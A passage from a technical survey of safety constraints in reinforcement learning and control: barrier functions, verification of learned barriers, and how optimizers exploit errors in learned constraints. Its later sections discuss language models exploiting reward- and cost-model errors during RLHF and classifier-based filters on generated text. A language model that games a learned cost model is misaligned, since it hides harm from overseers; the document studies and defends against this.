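Suppose the limit is 25 and the normal update resumes only when the estimated cost falls to 20 or less. If successive policies have estimated costs of 24, 26, 23, 21, 19 and 22, recovery begins at 26 and continues at 23 and 21, although both are under the limit. The normal update resumes at 19 and stays in use at 22 because the cost has not exceeded 25 again.

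Milosevic and colleagues introduced the lower threshold because a policy that starts out infeasible can otherwise get stuck at the limit. The barrier helps explain this because, with the settings used earlier, an update under the logarithmic version can use at most 13.5% of the slack. A policy that resumes at a cost of 24.9 can raise its cost by only about 0.01, while one that resumes at 20 can raise it by 0.68.

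The gap also protects against noise. If the cost estimate has a standard error of 2, a policy whose true cost is exactly 25 appears below 25 half the time, but below 20 less than 1% of the time. In the C-TRPO experiments, hysteresis slightly lowered the reward.

When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates on the Ant task, cost regret grew with the noise, but the final reward fell only slightly at a noise level of 0.5. Tracking only the reward would therefore have missed most of the damage. On most tasks without added noise, violations became rarer during training, which they take as a sign that the cost estimates improve.

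Recovery limits how long a violation lasts, but it starts only after the program detects one. More episodes per update or a lower cost limit during training can prevent some violations.

### Softened barriers

A softened barrier has a value and a slope everywhere, so it needs no separate recovery rule. *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2015) uses one in a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. With an ordinary barrier, a disturbance or a faulty sensor reading can leave the planning problem without a solution and crash the controller.

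Their relaxed barrier follows the logarithm until the slack s falls to a chosen width r, then continues as a smooth penalty. The quadratic version is

−log s for s > r

½[((s − 2r)/r)² − 1] − log r for s ≤ r

The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature at s = r. At the boundary the slope is −2/r, so with a barrier weight of η the push back is 2η/r, where the logarithm's would be infinite. If the objective pulls harder than that, the solution lies outside the limit. In the toy problem with a pull of c, the slack below r is

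s = 2r − c·r²/η

With η = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the solution crosses the limit at c = 4. Another extension, exp(1 − s/r) − 1 − log r, rises faster outside the limit, but its push at the boundary is also finite, about 2.7η/r.

A simpler option is to continue the logarithm along a straight line starting at s = r, so that the push never exceeds η/r. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, apply a linear smoothed barrier to a safety critic, a network that estimates future costs.

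P2BPO, by Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, uses a permeable barrier, which lets part of the penalty leak into the safe side. Its basic shape is the softplus function, a rounded version of the linear penalty:

(χ/b)·log(1 + exp(−b·s))

The strength χ sets the size of the penalty, and b sets how sharply it turns on. The push is χ/2 at the limit and never exceeds χ. The table gives the slack in the toy problem with η = 0.1, r = 0.05, χ = 4 and b = 10.

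| Pull c | Logarithm | Quadratic extension | Exponential extension | Straight-line extension | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.030 | no solution | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.03 | no solution | no solution |
| 100 | 0.001 | −2.4 | −0.15 | no solution | no solution |

"No solution" means that x grows without limit. Outside the feasible region, the quadratic extension acts like a quadratic penalty, while the straight line and softplus act like linear penalties and have the same threshold problem. With the quadratic extension, the solution stays feasible only if r ≤ 2η/λ, so the designer again needs an upper bound on the unknown multiplier λ.

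Feller and Ebenbauer acknowledge that relaxation in principle allows arbitrarily large violations, but they show how to bound them in advance. For a given starting state, the barrier's value throughout the run is at most the difference between the relaxed problem's planned cost and the lowest possible cost without constraints, divided by η.

Suppose this limit is 5 and the slack at the target state is 1. With their version of the quadratic barrier, shifted so that it does not move the target, the violation is at most 0.093 when r = 0.1 and zero when r = 0.01. More generally, if a suitable unrelaxed problem has a strictly feasible plan from the starting state, a small enough r prevents any violation. These proofs assume an exact linear model without disturbances, so they don't cover the sensor faults that motivated the relaxation.

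Reducing r to make the barrier harder to cross also makes the function harder to minimize, because its curvature can reach η/r². With η = 0.1 and r = 0.05, gradient descent in the toy problem needs a step size below 0.05 to settle at a point where the curvature is at its maximum. With r = 0.005, the limit falls to 0.0005.

P2BPO instead adapts its barrier's strength by updating χ after each iteration, the same way Lagrangian methods update their multiplier. The barrier's push can therefore eventually match any fixed pull from the objective, but only after enough violations.

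Dey and colleagues prove that, with m constraints, the best value of the softened problem is at most m·log 2/b worse than the original's. This bound does not limit constraint violations, although they present it as support for constraint satisfaction. In the toy problem with χ = 1 and c = 2, the bound holds even though the softened objective keeps improving however far x moves past the limit.

P2BPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. On eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, its average cost after training exceeded the limit only once, at 27. IPO, which uses an ordinary logarithmic barrier, exceeded it on seven tasks, with costs of up to 143. On the seven tasks where P2BPO stayed within the limit, it had the highest reward of the methods that did so, though on one of them its reward was −0.2. Its cost was within three units of the limit on six tasks, so the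 leaked penalty did not leave a wide margin.

### Telling the errors apart in logs

These errors produce different patterns in a log of h or the slack, and changing one setting at a time helps confirm the cause.

| Cause | Pattern in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too long | h changes sign from one sample to the next near the boundary | Shorten the step until αΔ is below 1 |
| Motion between samples | h looks safe at every sample, but collisions still happen | Record the state more often than the controller acts |
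| Steady disturbance | h settles at a constant negative value | Double α, which should halve the violation |
| Actuators weaker than in the model | h keeps falling while the action is at its maximum | Compare the measured response with the model's |
| Noisy cost estimates | Invalid numbers in the loss, or frequent switches into recovery | Re-estimate the same policy's cost from new episodes |
| Softened barrier | Steady negative slack while the loss looks normal | Reduce r, or raise χ, and see whether the slack recovers |

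A biased cost estimate may leave no pattern in the log. If the estimate is always 10% too low, a policy with a true cost of 27.7 is logged at 24.9, and recovery never starts. Collecting more episodes does not help if the program applies the same biased estimator to them. The error shows up only when someone compares the estimates with costs measured another way.

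## Learning a barrier function and checking it

A formula for h is easy to find for a car heading towards a wall, because the stopping distance depends only on the speed and the brakes. For a walking robot, usually nobody can write down the set of states from which some action always keeps the system safe, so engineers train a neural network to serve as h. The network is only a candidate barrier until someone proves it valid.

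An older approach, sum-of-squares programming, uses convex optimization to find a polynomial h. It generally requires polynomial dynamics and a careful choice of the polynomial's terms, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. Neural networks avoid both restrictions, but checking them takes far more computing time.

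Much of this research concerns barrier certificates, which apply the same idea to a system whose controller is already fixed, so checking one does not involve choosing an action.

### Training the network

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample states and label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Train a network h on a loss that penalizes wrong signs and violations of the barrier condition.
3. Search for a counterexample, meaning a state where h breaks one of the requirements.
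4. Add any counterexamples to the samples and retrain, until the search proves that none exist.

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a loop in which a learner proposes candidate barrier certificates and a verifier either proves a candidate valid or returns counterexamples. The learner can propose invalid candidates, because the loop accepts only those the verifier has proved valid.

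In its simplest form, the loss is a weighted sum of three averages:

- max(0, m − h) over the safe samples
- max(0, m + h) over the unsafe samples
- max(0, −(ḣ* + α·h)) over the safe samples

Here m is a small margin, and ḣ* is the highest rate of change of h that any permitted action can produce. The first two parts make h positive on safe samples and negative on unsafe ones, and the third enforces the barrier condition.

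Vertovec and colleagues use a smoothed version of this loss. They train on the first two parts, then gradually increase the weight of the third. They also add an extra penalty for the unsafe samples with the highest h. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) instead builds the user's unsafe set into the formula for h, so the loss has less to enforce.

The parts of the loss can conflict. The earlier car needs 25 meters to stop from 20 m/s. If it is 20 meters from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, so a simple labelling rule marks the state as safe. The first part of the loss then pushes h toward positive values there, but a valid h must be negative. A valid barrier can therefore have a positive loss.

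### What a low loss leaves open

An invalid barrier can also have a very low loss. Suppose a point moves in a box with x between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, and every state with x > 1 is unsafe. The trained network gives h = 1 − x almost everywhere, but h = 1.05 − x in a horizontal strip 0.01 wide. In that strip, it wrongly classifies the states between x = 1 and x = 1.05 as safe. These states make up 0.025% of the box.

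A uniform random sample of 5,000 states misses this region 29% of the time. If one state lands there, it adds at most about 0.00002 to the loss, ignoring the margin m. Yet a safety filter that uses this h lets any point in the strip move through the wall, almost to x = 1.05.

The barrier condition fails if the barrier function h must decrease at even one state on the boundary, whatever the controller does. The safe set is then not forward invariant. Trajectories that start elsewhere may reach that state by moving along the boundary, and training for reward can steer a policy towards it.

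A loss of zero is a proof only if the loss covers every state. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states instead of sampled points, so a network whose loss reaches zero is a valid certificate.

### Covering the state space with samples

The obvious alternative to random samples is a fine grid. A spacing of 0.01 gives 100 points per unit of length, so if each state variable spans one unit, the grid has 10⁴ points for two variables, 10¹² for six and 10²⁰ for ten. At a million checks per second, checking every point takes a hundredth of a second for two variables, more than 11 days for six and about three million years for ten.

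Checking the condition at grid points also doesn't show that it holds between them unless there is a limit on how fast its value can change. Suppose the value changes by at most L per unit of distance (a Lipschitz bound). With n variables, every state is within 0.005√n of a grid point, so the condition holds everywhere if it holds at each grid point with a margin of 0.005√n·L. For L = 10, this margin is 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.12 in six. Halving the margin requires halving the grid spacing, which multiplies the number of points by four in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

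Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use such a bound during training, for systems that move in discrete time steps. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and make h linear on each one. At every corner they measure where the system goes next and require, in the sign convention used here,

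h(next state) > γ·h(state) + b·L·c

This is the earlier discrete-time filter rule with a margin added. The factor γ can differ between triangles, b limits the slope of h, L limits how strongly the next state depends on the current state and action, and c is the size of the triangle. With b = 1, L = 2 and c = 0.01, the margin is 0.02. Strong and colleagues impose these inequalities as hard constraints in an optimization problem, so any solution is a valid barrier. They demonstrate the method only on systems with two state variables.

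Some systems have extra structure that removes the exponential growth. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a traffic model, for example, adding cars now never reduces the number of cars later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems in which raising a state variable never makes an unsafe state safe.

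One method divides the state space into boxes and uses a network that is itself monotone. The simplest version checks only two corners of each box. If the network classifies the lowest corner as safe, it must also classify the state that follows the highest corner as safe. Every state in the box lies between these two corners, so zero loss on them proves safety for the whole box.

Alavi and colleagues compare this with a general method based on Lipschitz bounds, using population models of increasing size. With two variables, the general method needed a million samples and theirs needed nine. With three, the general method had not converged after 12 hours. Their method handled 100 variables with 107 samples in about ten seconds. The largest system they certified, a network of oscillators modeled on a power grid, had 13,659 variables and took 13 minutes.

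The sample counts stay low only if the number of boxes stays fixed as variables are added. Training may never reach zero loss, and the user must know that the system is monotone. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the certificate must then hold for the larger system.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver works with formulas instead of samples. The user gives it the negation of the requirement, for example "there is a state where h is non-negative and no permitted action satisfies the condition". If the solver proves that no such state exists, the requirement holds everywhere.

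For polynomial formulas, solvers such as Z3 can in principle always decide whether a solution exists. For formulas with sines or exponentials, engineers often use dReal, which works with a small numerical tolerance δ. dReal may return δ-sat, which means only that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution. This result neither proves nor disproves that the barrier is valid.

These solvers are slow even for small systems. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2025) train networks that certify both that a system avoids obstacles and that it settles at its target. For an oscillator with two state variables, training took about 600 seconds. Checking took another 700 seconds with one obstacle and 300 with two. In another example, the check left a thin layer next to the unsafe region unverified, where trajectories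 that stay close to the boundary end up.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation replaces the network with simpler functions that enclose it. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input y if y is positive and zero otherwise. For y between −1 and 2, the output lies between 0 and the line ⅔(y + 1). The upper bound is loosest at y = 0, where the output is 0 and the line gives ⅔. Splitting the interval at 0 makes the bounds exact on both parts.

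Vertovec and colleagues propagate such bounds through every layer and extend them to the network's slopes. Combining these with bounds on the dynamics gives linear bounds on the barrier condition over a small region of states. If the linear bounds prove that the condition holds, the region needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise the algorithm splits the region in two and checks each half. Most of the splitting happens where h or the barrier condition is close to zero.

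They tested six trained candidates on standard problems and two new ones, including a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables. The method verified all six on an ordinary desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The table compares the method's running time with dReal's on the same networks.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
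| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal in both cases that dReal finished. Four of the candidates have the same two hidden layers, but their number of regions ranges from about 1,400 to three million, so that number can depend more on the system than on the size of the network.

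The number of regions still grows quickly with the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar splitting method to check functions that prove stability, and warns that such checks can become intractable as the dimension grows.

### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network h divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each one. Its gradient on each piece is a constant vector w, so under a fixed controller, the rate of change ḣ is w·f(x), where f(x) is the system's velocity. The safe set is forward invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every state on the set's boundary, in every piece the boundary crosses.

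*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm picks a state where h is positive and one where h is negative, then repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a piece on the boundary. From there it moves to neighboring pieces through shared faces until it has visited the whole boundary, assuming the boundary is connected. On each piece, an optimizer looks for a violation. For nonlinear systems, dReal then tries to prove that none exists.

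The algorithm verified or refuted all 24 trained candidates in the tests, which covered four systems with two, three, four and six state variables. It refuted at least seven, so training had produced a false barrier more than a quarter of the time. Most of the refuted networks were among the larger ones for their system. An earlier exact method could verify only five of the 24 and could not refute any.

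Checking a 24-neuron network for a six-dimensional system took about 8,000 times as long as checking a 32-neuron network for a two-dimensional one. For the four-dimensional system, increasing the network from two layers of 8 neurons to two layers of 24 multiplied the time by about 2,900. These networks are far smaller than the 588,400-parameter policy trained with LB-SGD on Safety Gym.

### Language models that propose barriers

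A solver has much less work to do when h is a short formula than when it is a network. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find such formulas. Its benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and in 68 of them the language model must also design the controller.

In one of the easier problems, each step moves the state from (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), which is 100 times closer to the origin. The answer is the barrier function h = 0.5 − x₁² − x₂², in the sign convention used here. h is at least 0.0375 on all starting states and at most −0.0625 on all unsafe ones, and it never falls from one step to the next.

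The full framework first retrieves a similar problem it has already solved, and a language model then proposes a barrier. A quick screen tests the proposal on 5,000 sampled states, and SMT solvers check it if it passes. After a failure, the model receives the violated conditions and any counterexamples. It gets up to five rounds, with up to four refinements in each.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems from a single prompt and 90 with the full framework, while ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46, respectively. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 were first attempts, so in the other 41 cases at least one earlier proposal had failed the checks. The ten unsolved systems had complicated dynamics, some combining trigonometric and exponential terms. They remained unsolved either because the model found no valid barrier or because the solvers could not determine whether a proposed barrier was valid.

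Both models are now old. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results with a stronger checker. When the SMT solvers cannot settle a condition, a language model tries to write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every step. If the proof fails, it goes back to the model with the error and the remaining goal.

In one example, the candidate is h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², and the dynamics contain a cosine. The solver ran out of time on the boundary condition, but the third Lean proof succeeded, showing that ḣ is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle where h = 0. The proof needs only simple bounds, such as 1 + cos x₁ ≥ 0.

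Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 105 problems, some of them stability tasks. Their system solved 81, compared with 57 when it used only SMT solvers and 60 when it used only Lean. It also solved eight of the ten systems that Taheri and colleagues' framework had failed to solve. SMT solvers alone confirmed only 59 of the 81 final answers. A valid barrier can therefore fail a check because the checker is too weak.

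They also rechecked answers from five earlier tools, which together had solved 19 of the 51 problems they supported. Each tool had used its own conditions, some of which allowed a numerical tolerance or left out a small neighborhood of the target. Only 11 of the 19 answers passed under the exact conditions. BarrierBench's checker may also replace difficult terms with Taylor approximations, and a proof about the approximation applies to the original problem only if someone bounds the error.

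### What a passed check covers

A passed check proves that h satisfies its conditions for the dynamics model, permitted actions and unsafe set used in the check. One BarrierBench problem lets the controller use actions of any size, so the proof does not show that a real motor is strong enough to carry out the controller's actions.

The proof also covers only the region of states the user chose. For the cart and pole, Vertovec and colleagues check pole angles of up to 30 degrees. Their unsafe set depends only on the cart's position, and their formula does not require h to be negative at the 30-degree limit. Someone must therefore show separately that the pole cannot swing past that angle while h is positive.

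If the model of the dynamics is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real system. *Learning Barrier Certificates* uses a model learned from data, and Alavi and colleagues' proofs apply to the simulator that supplied their samples. A robust barrier can remain valid despite model errors up to a known size.

Errors in perception are a separate problem, because h takes the true state as its input, while a robot has only an estimate from its sensors. Suppose a camera overestimates the distance to the wall by one meter, and the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². The car can then hit the wall at up to 4 m/s while the estimated h stays positive.

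The labels can be wrong too. If nobody marks a glass door as an obstacle, a robot may drive into it even though its barrier function was fully verified. The counterexample search cannot find this mistake because it uses the same definition of unsafe as the training.

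## What optimization pressure does to a learned constraint

A robot might never go near the unmarked glass door from the previous section unless the door lies on the fastest route and the robot earns reward for speed. An optimizer searches for high-scoring options that the learned constraint rates as safe. An unsafe option qualifies only if that rating is wrong, so the search selects for such errors.

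*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) argues that choosing the most aggressively optimized policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk is underestimated. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler et al., 2025) makes the same point about mathematical programs, where solvers seek out extreme points and so systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint.

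### How many candidates it takes

Suppose every candidate has a true slack of −0.5, and the estimate adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25. A candidate looks safe only if its error exceeds 0.5, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The table shows what happens when an optimizer tries several independent candidates.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one looks safe | Average of the highest estimated slack |
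|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 21% | −0.12 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.31 |

An estimator that is right about 97.7% of these candidates thus fails 90% of the time against a search of 100.

If some candidates are safe, how often the optimizer picks an unsafe one depends on how reward relates to safety. Suppose 50 candidates have a true slack of 0.5 and 50 have −0.5. On average, about 49 of the safe candidates and one of the unsafe ones pass. If reward is unrelated to safety, the optimizer picks an unsafe candidate about 2% of the time. But if the unsafe candidates all have higher rewards than the safe ones, it picks an unsafe one whenever any of them passes, which is 68% of the time.

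### Why a barrier can do worse than rejection

Rejection uses the estimated slack only to decide whether a candidate passes. A barrier also rewards candidates for having more of it. Take two options that both have a reward of 1, and score each by its reward minus the barrier term, with η = 0.1:

- The safe option has a true and estimated slack of 0.2, so it scores 1 + 0.1·log 0.2 = 0.84.
- The unsafe option has an estimated slack of 0.8, so it scores 1 + 0.1·log 0.8 = 0.98.

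Rejection ranks the two options equally, while the barrier ranks the unsafe one higher and would still do so if that option's reward were 0.13 lower.

Preferring a large estimated slack is often sensible. Suppose half of all candidates have a true slack of 0.2, the other half have −0.5, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. The odds that a candidate is safe are then about 50 to 1 if its estimated slack is 0.2, and about 40,000 to 1 if it is 0.8. In this case the barrier steers the optimizer towards candidates that are more likely to be safe.

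Problems arise when the slack estimates are much less accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose 1,000 candidates resemble the training data, with a true slack of 0.2 and an error of 0.05. Another 1,000 are unfamiliar, with a true slack of −0.5 and an error of 0.5. Nearly all the familiar candidates have a positive estimated slack, as do about 159 of the unfamiliar ones. If all rewards are equal, rejecting candidates with negative estimates and choosing randomly among the rest picks an unsafe candidate 14% of the time. The barrier favors the largest estimated slack, so it picks an unsafe candidate almost every time, because the highest familiar estimate is around 0.36 and about 40 unfamiliar candidates exceed it.

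### Safe Bayesian optimization with a wrong model

SafeOpt, which an earlier section compared with LB-SGD, shows what happens when the model behind a safety estimate is wrong. It uses a Gaussian process to compute an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ at every point, and takes μ − βσ as its cautious estimate. SafeOpt may move from a known safe point to another point if the cautious estimate at the safe point, minus the largest possible drop between the two, is above the safety threshold.

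With the right β, these bounds hold at all points at once with high probability, so an optimizer is unlikely to find a point where they fail, however it searches. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that this is true even if an adversary chooses the constraint, as long as the constraint's norm, which measures how large and wiggly a function is, stays below a known bound B. But users rarely know B, and the theoretical β is often too cautious to be useful, so implementations have simply set β to 2, 3 or 4.

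Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 evaluations per run. In the table, "performance" is how far the final choice gets from the safety threshold toward the function's maximum.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never start exploring | Performance |
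|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the 1% the user allowed. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and on the worst one the rate was 13 times that limit. Setting B too high is safe but often leaves the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

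LoSBO, the variant that Fiedler and colleagues propose, does not use the statistical model to determine which points are safe. It rates a point as safe if a nearby measurement, minus a noise bound and minus a slope bound times the distance, is above the threshold. For example, if a measurement is 0.5 above the threshold, with noise of at most 0.02 and a slope of at most 2, every point within 0.24 of the measured point is safe. The model is used only to choose where to sample inside the safe region, so a bad model hurts performance but does not affect safety. The slope bound still has to be right. In the experiments, it was taken from the true function and increased by 10%, but a real user would not have that function.

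These results show that a wrong model causes violations, but they are only a mild test of selection. SafeOpt maximizes the same function that has to stay above the threshold, so the best points are also the safest. It crosses the threshold because it explores to the edge of the region its model classifies as safe. The search is also short, at 20 evaluations. In a separate test with randomly placed data, the β = 2 bounds failed to contain the true function at one or more points in an average of 27% of data sets, while only about 4% of SafeOpt runs ended in a violation. The two setups differ, but 20 evaluations were probably too few in most runs to reach the points where the bounds were wrong.

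A year later, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) still reported no way to derive a norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead uses data to estimate the norm, deliberately overestimating it, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

### Learned cost models for language models

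In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train a language model to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost model for harmfulness and maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model is trained on comparisons to give the more harmful of two responses a higher cost, and on safe/unsafe labels to put the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero.

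Safe RLHF uses an adjustable multiplier, as PPO-Lag does, and updates it from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. Suppose the limit is 0 and the language model finds a style of harmful answer that deserves a cost of 2 but that the cost model scores at −1. The multiplier then falls, so training puts less weight on avoiding harm when it should put more.

The best evidence that language models find such errors comes from reward models. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarizes the typical pattern, in which the proxy's score almost always keeps rising while the true score improves for a while and then often declines. Larger proxies and more data reduce the problem.

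A cost limit should be under less of this pressure than a reward. A Lagrangian method gains nothing by lowering the estimated cost once it is below the limit, whereas a reward can always go higher. A barrier would keep pushing the cost down. But while the limit is active, the language model still gains from any response that has a high reward and a mistakenly low cost estimate.

Constraints can also counter overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues. They first train without the constraint to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks, then train again with a constraint that holds the proxy score at that value. Finding the peak requires a trustworthy gold score, which developers usually lack.

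Later work has strengthened the constraint but still relies on learned costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the expected cost to stay below the limit with high probability. This accounts for chance variation in the sampled responses, but not for errors in the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a small model using the reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released.

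*BeaverTails* (2023) shows a clear drop in cost after fine-tuning, as scored by a fixed cost model, and the high-confidence paper's plots also use its own trained cost model. Learned cost would fall in the same way whether the responses became harmless or the language model had learned to exploit the cost model's errors. Only people, or a judge that played no part in training, can tell the difference, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts.

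### Barrier filters on generated text

*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) applies a safety filter to text as a language model writes it. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The barrier function h is a sentiment classifier's "positive" score minus the larger of its "negative" and "neutral" scores. The filter uses the discrete-time rule from the section on control barrier functions, so each new token can lower h by at most a fraction q. It discards every token that breaks the rule, and the language model samples from the rest in proportion to their original probabilities.

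The filter was tested with Llama 3 8B on 50 openings from Reddit posts, chosen because the classifier rated the unfiltered model's continuations as non-positive. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then scored the results on scales from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Positiveness | Naturalness | Discarded tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 |
| q = 1 (h must only stay non-negative) | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 |
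| q = 0.6 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 |
| q = 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 |
| q = 0 (h may never fall) | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 |

The filter kept h positive, but for q between 0.2 and 1 the judge's scores improved only modestly. Part of this gap may come from the classifier, which was trained on whole texts but here rates fragments. The judge may also contribute, because it is instructed to consider how often positive words occur and so gives mildly positive texts low scores. Measuring how much of the gap is due to selection would require the judge's scores for ordinary texts that the classifier also rates as positive.

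The strictest setting puts the most pressure on the classifier. The filter discarded about 350 tokens for every one it added, and one sample ended in hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter". The judge rated these texts as more positive, so the pressure did not defeat the classifier's purpose, but the texts met the request only in a literal sense.

Miyaoka and Inoue also compared a filter that looks three tokens ahead with a method that always takes the candidate with the highest h. With five candidates per step, both methods produced only positive text, and the filter's text scored slightly higher for naturalness (0.727 against 0.701). This is weak evidence that checking a learned slack does less damage than maximizing it.

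Some newer filters act on the language model's hidden states. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train classifiers on these states and use them as barriers. When a state looks unsafe, the filter makes the smallest change to it that satisfies the barrier condition. Someone trying to fool the classifier would do almost the same calculation, so the change could improve the classifier's score without making the text safer. In their tests, the filter still substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack on four model families. They state that their guarantees depend on the learned barrier capturing the intended property.

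The theory doesn't establish that property either. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. A classifier can meet those assumptions even if it measures the wrong thing.

### Defenses

In the first example, every candidate has a true slack of −0.5. The table shows the chance that at least one of them is accepted under each of three defenses.

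| Defense | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | almost 100% |
| Average of a large ensemble, with half the error variance shared | 21% | almost 100% |
| Second, independent measurement of every candidate that passes | 5% | 99% |
| Margin of 0.41, which covers 90% of ordinary errors | 1.3% | 74% |

A lower confidence bound subtracts a margin from the estimated slack. To protect against selection, the margin must hold for all the candidates at once, just as LB-SGD's margins hold for all its steps. Keeping the overall risk at 1% requires a margin of 0.58 for one candidate, 0.93 for 100 and 1.40 for a million. The margin grows slowly, but the calculation assumes that we know the size and shape of the errors. For reward models, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) takes the same cautious approach by training against an adversarially chosen reward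 model.

An ensemble method trains several models and accepts a candidate only if most of them predict that it is feasible. Ovalle and colleagues call this a heuristic. Some experiments suggest that the solutions usually satisfy the true constraint, and do so more reliably with more models, but this isn't guaranteed. A large ensemble can also make the optimization problem intractable. Models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

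A calibrated margin is sized using the model's errors on held-out data. With 99 held-out points and a 90% target, the margin is the 90th smallest error. Ovalle and colleagues use a version that widens where the model is less certain, and in their case studies the solutions met the target rate of true feasibility. Their proof assumes that, among truly feasible points and separately among infeasible ones, whether a point passes the learned constraint is independent of whether the margin covers the model's error there. This assumption contradicts the selection argument, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

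Margins can also allow for a known gap between two classifiers. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) filter a toy transformer with two tokens. Under an ordinary barrier filter, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.080. A filter with an enforced margin of 0.1 and a target slack of 0.3 raised it to 0.340, though 1.3% of runs still fell below the margin. If the filter has to use a smooth stand-in for the real classifier, the margin must exceed the largest difference between them. With a margin of 0.1 and a difference of at most 0.03, the true slack is at least 0.07. An average difference of 0.03 would not guarantee this, because the filter may end up where the difference is largest.

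Collecting new labels for the candidates the optimizer chooses addresses the problem directly. In the first example, a candidate that passed by luck would pass a second, independent measurement only 2.3% of the time. Ovalle and colleagues describe trust-region methods that alternate between optimizing and evaluating the true constraint near the current solution, to keep the learned constraint accurate there. These methods need access to the true constraint and assume noise-free data.

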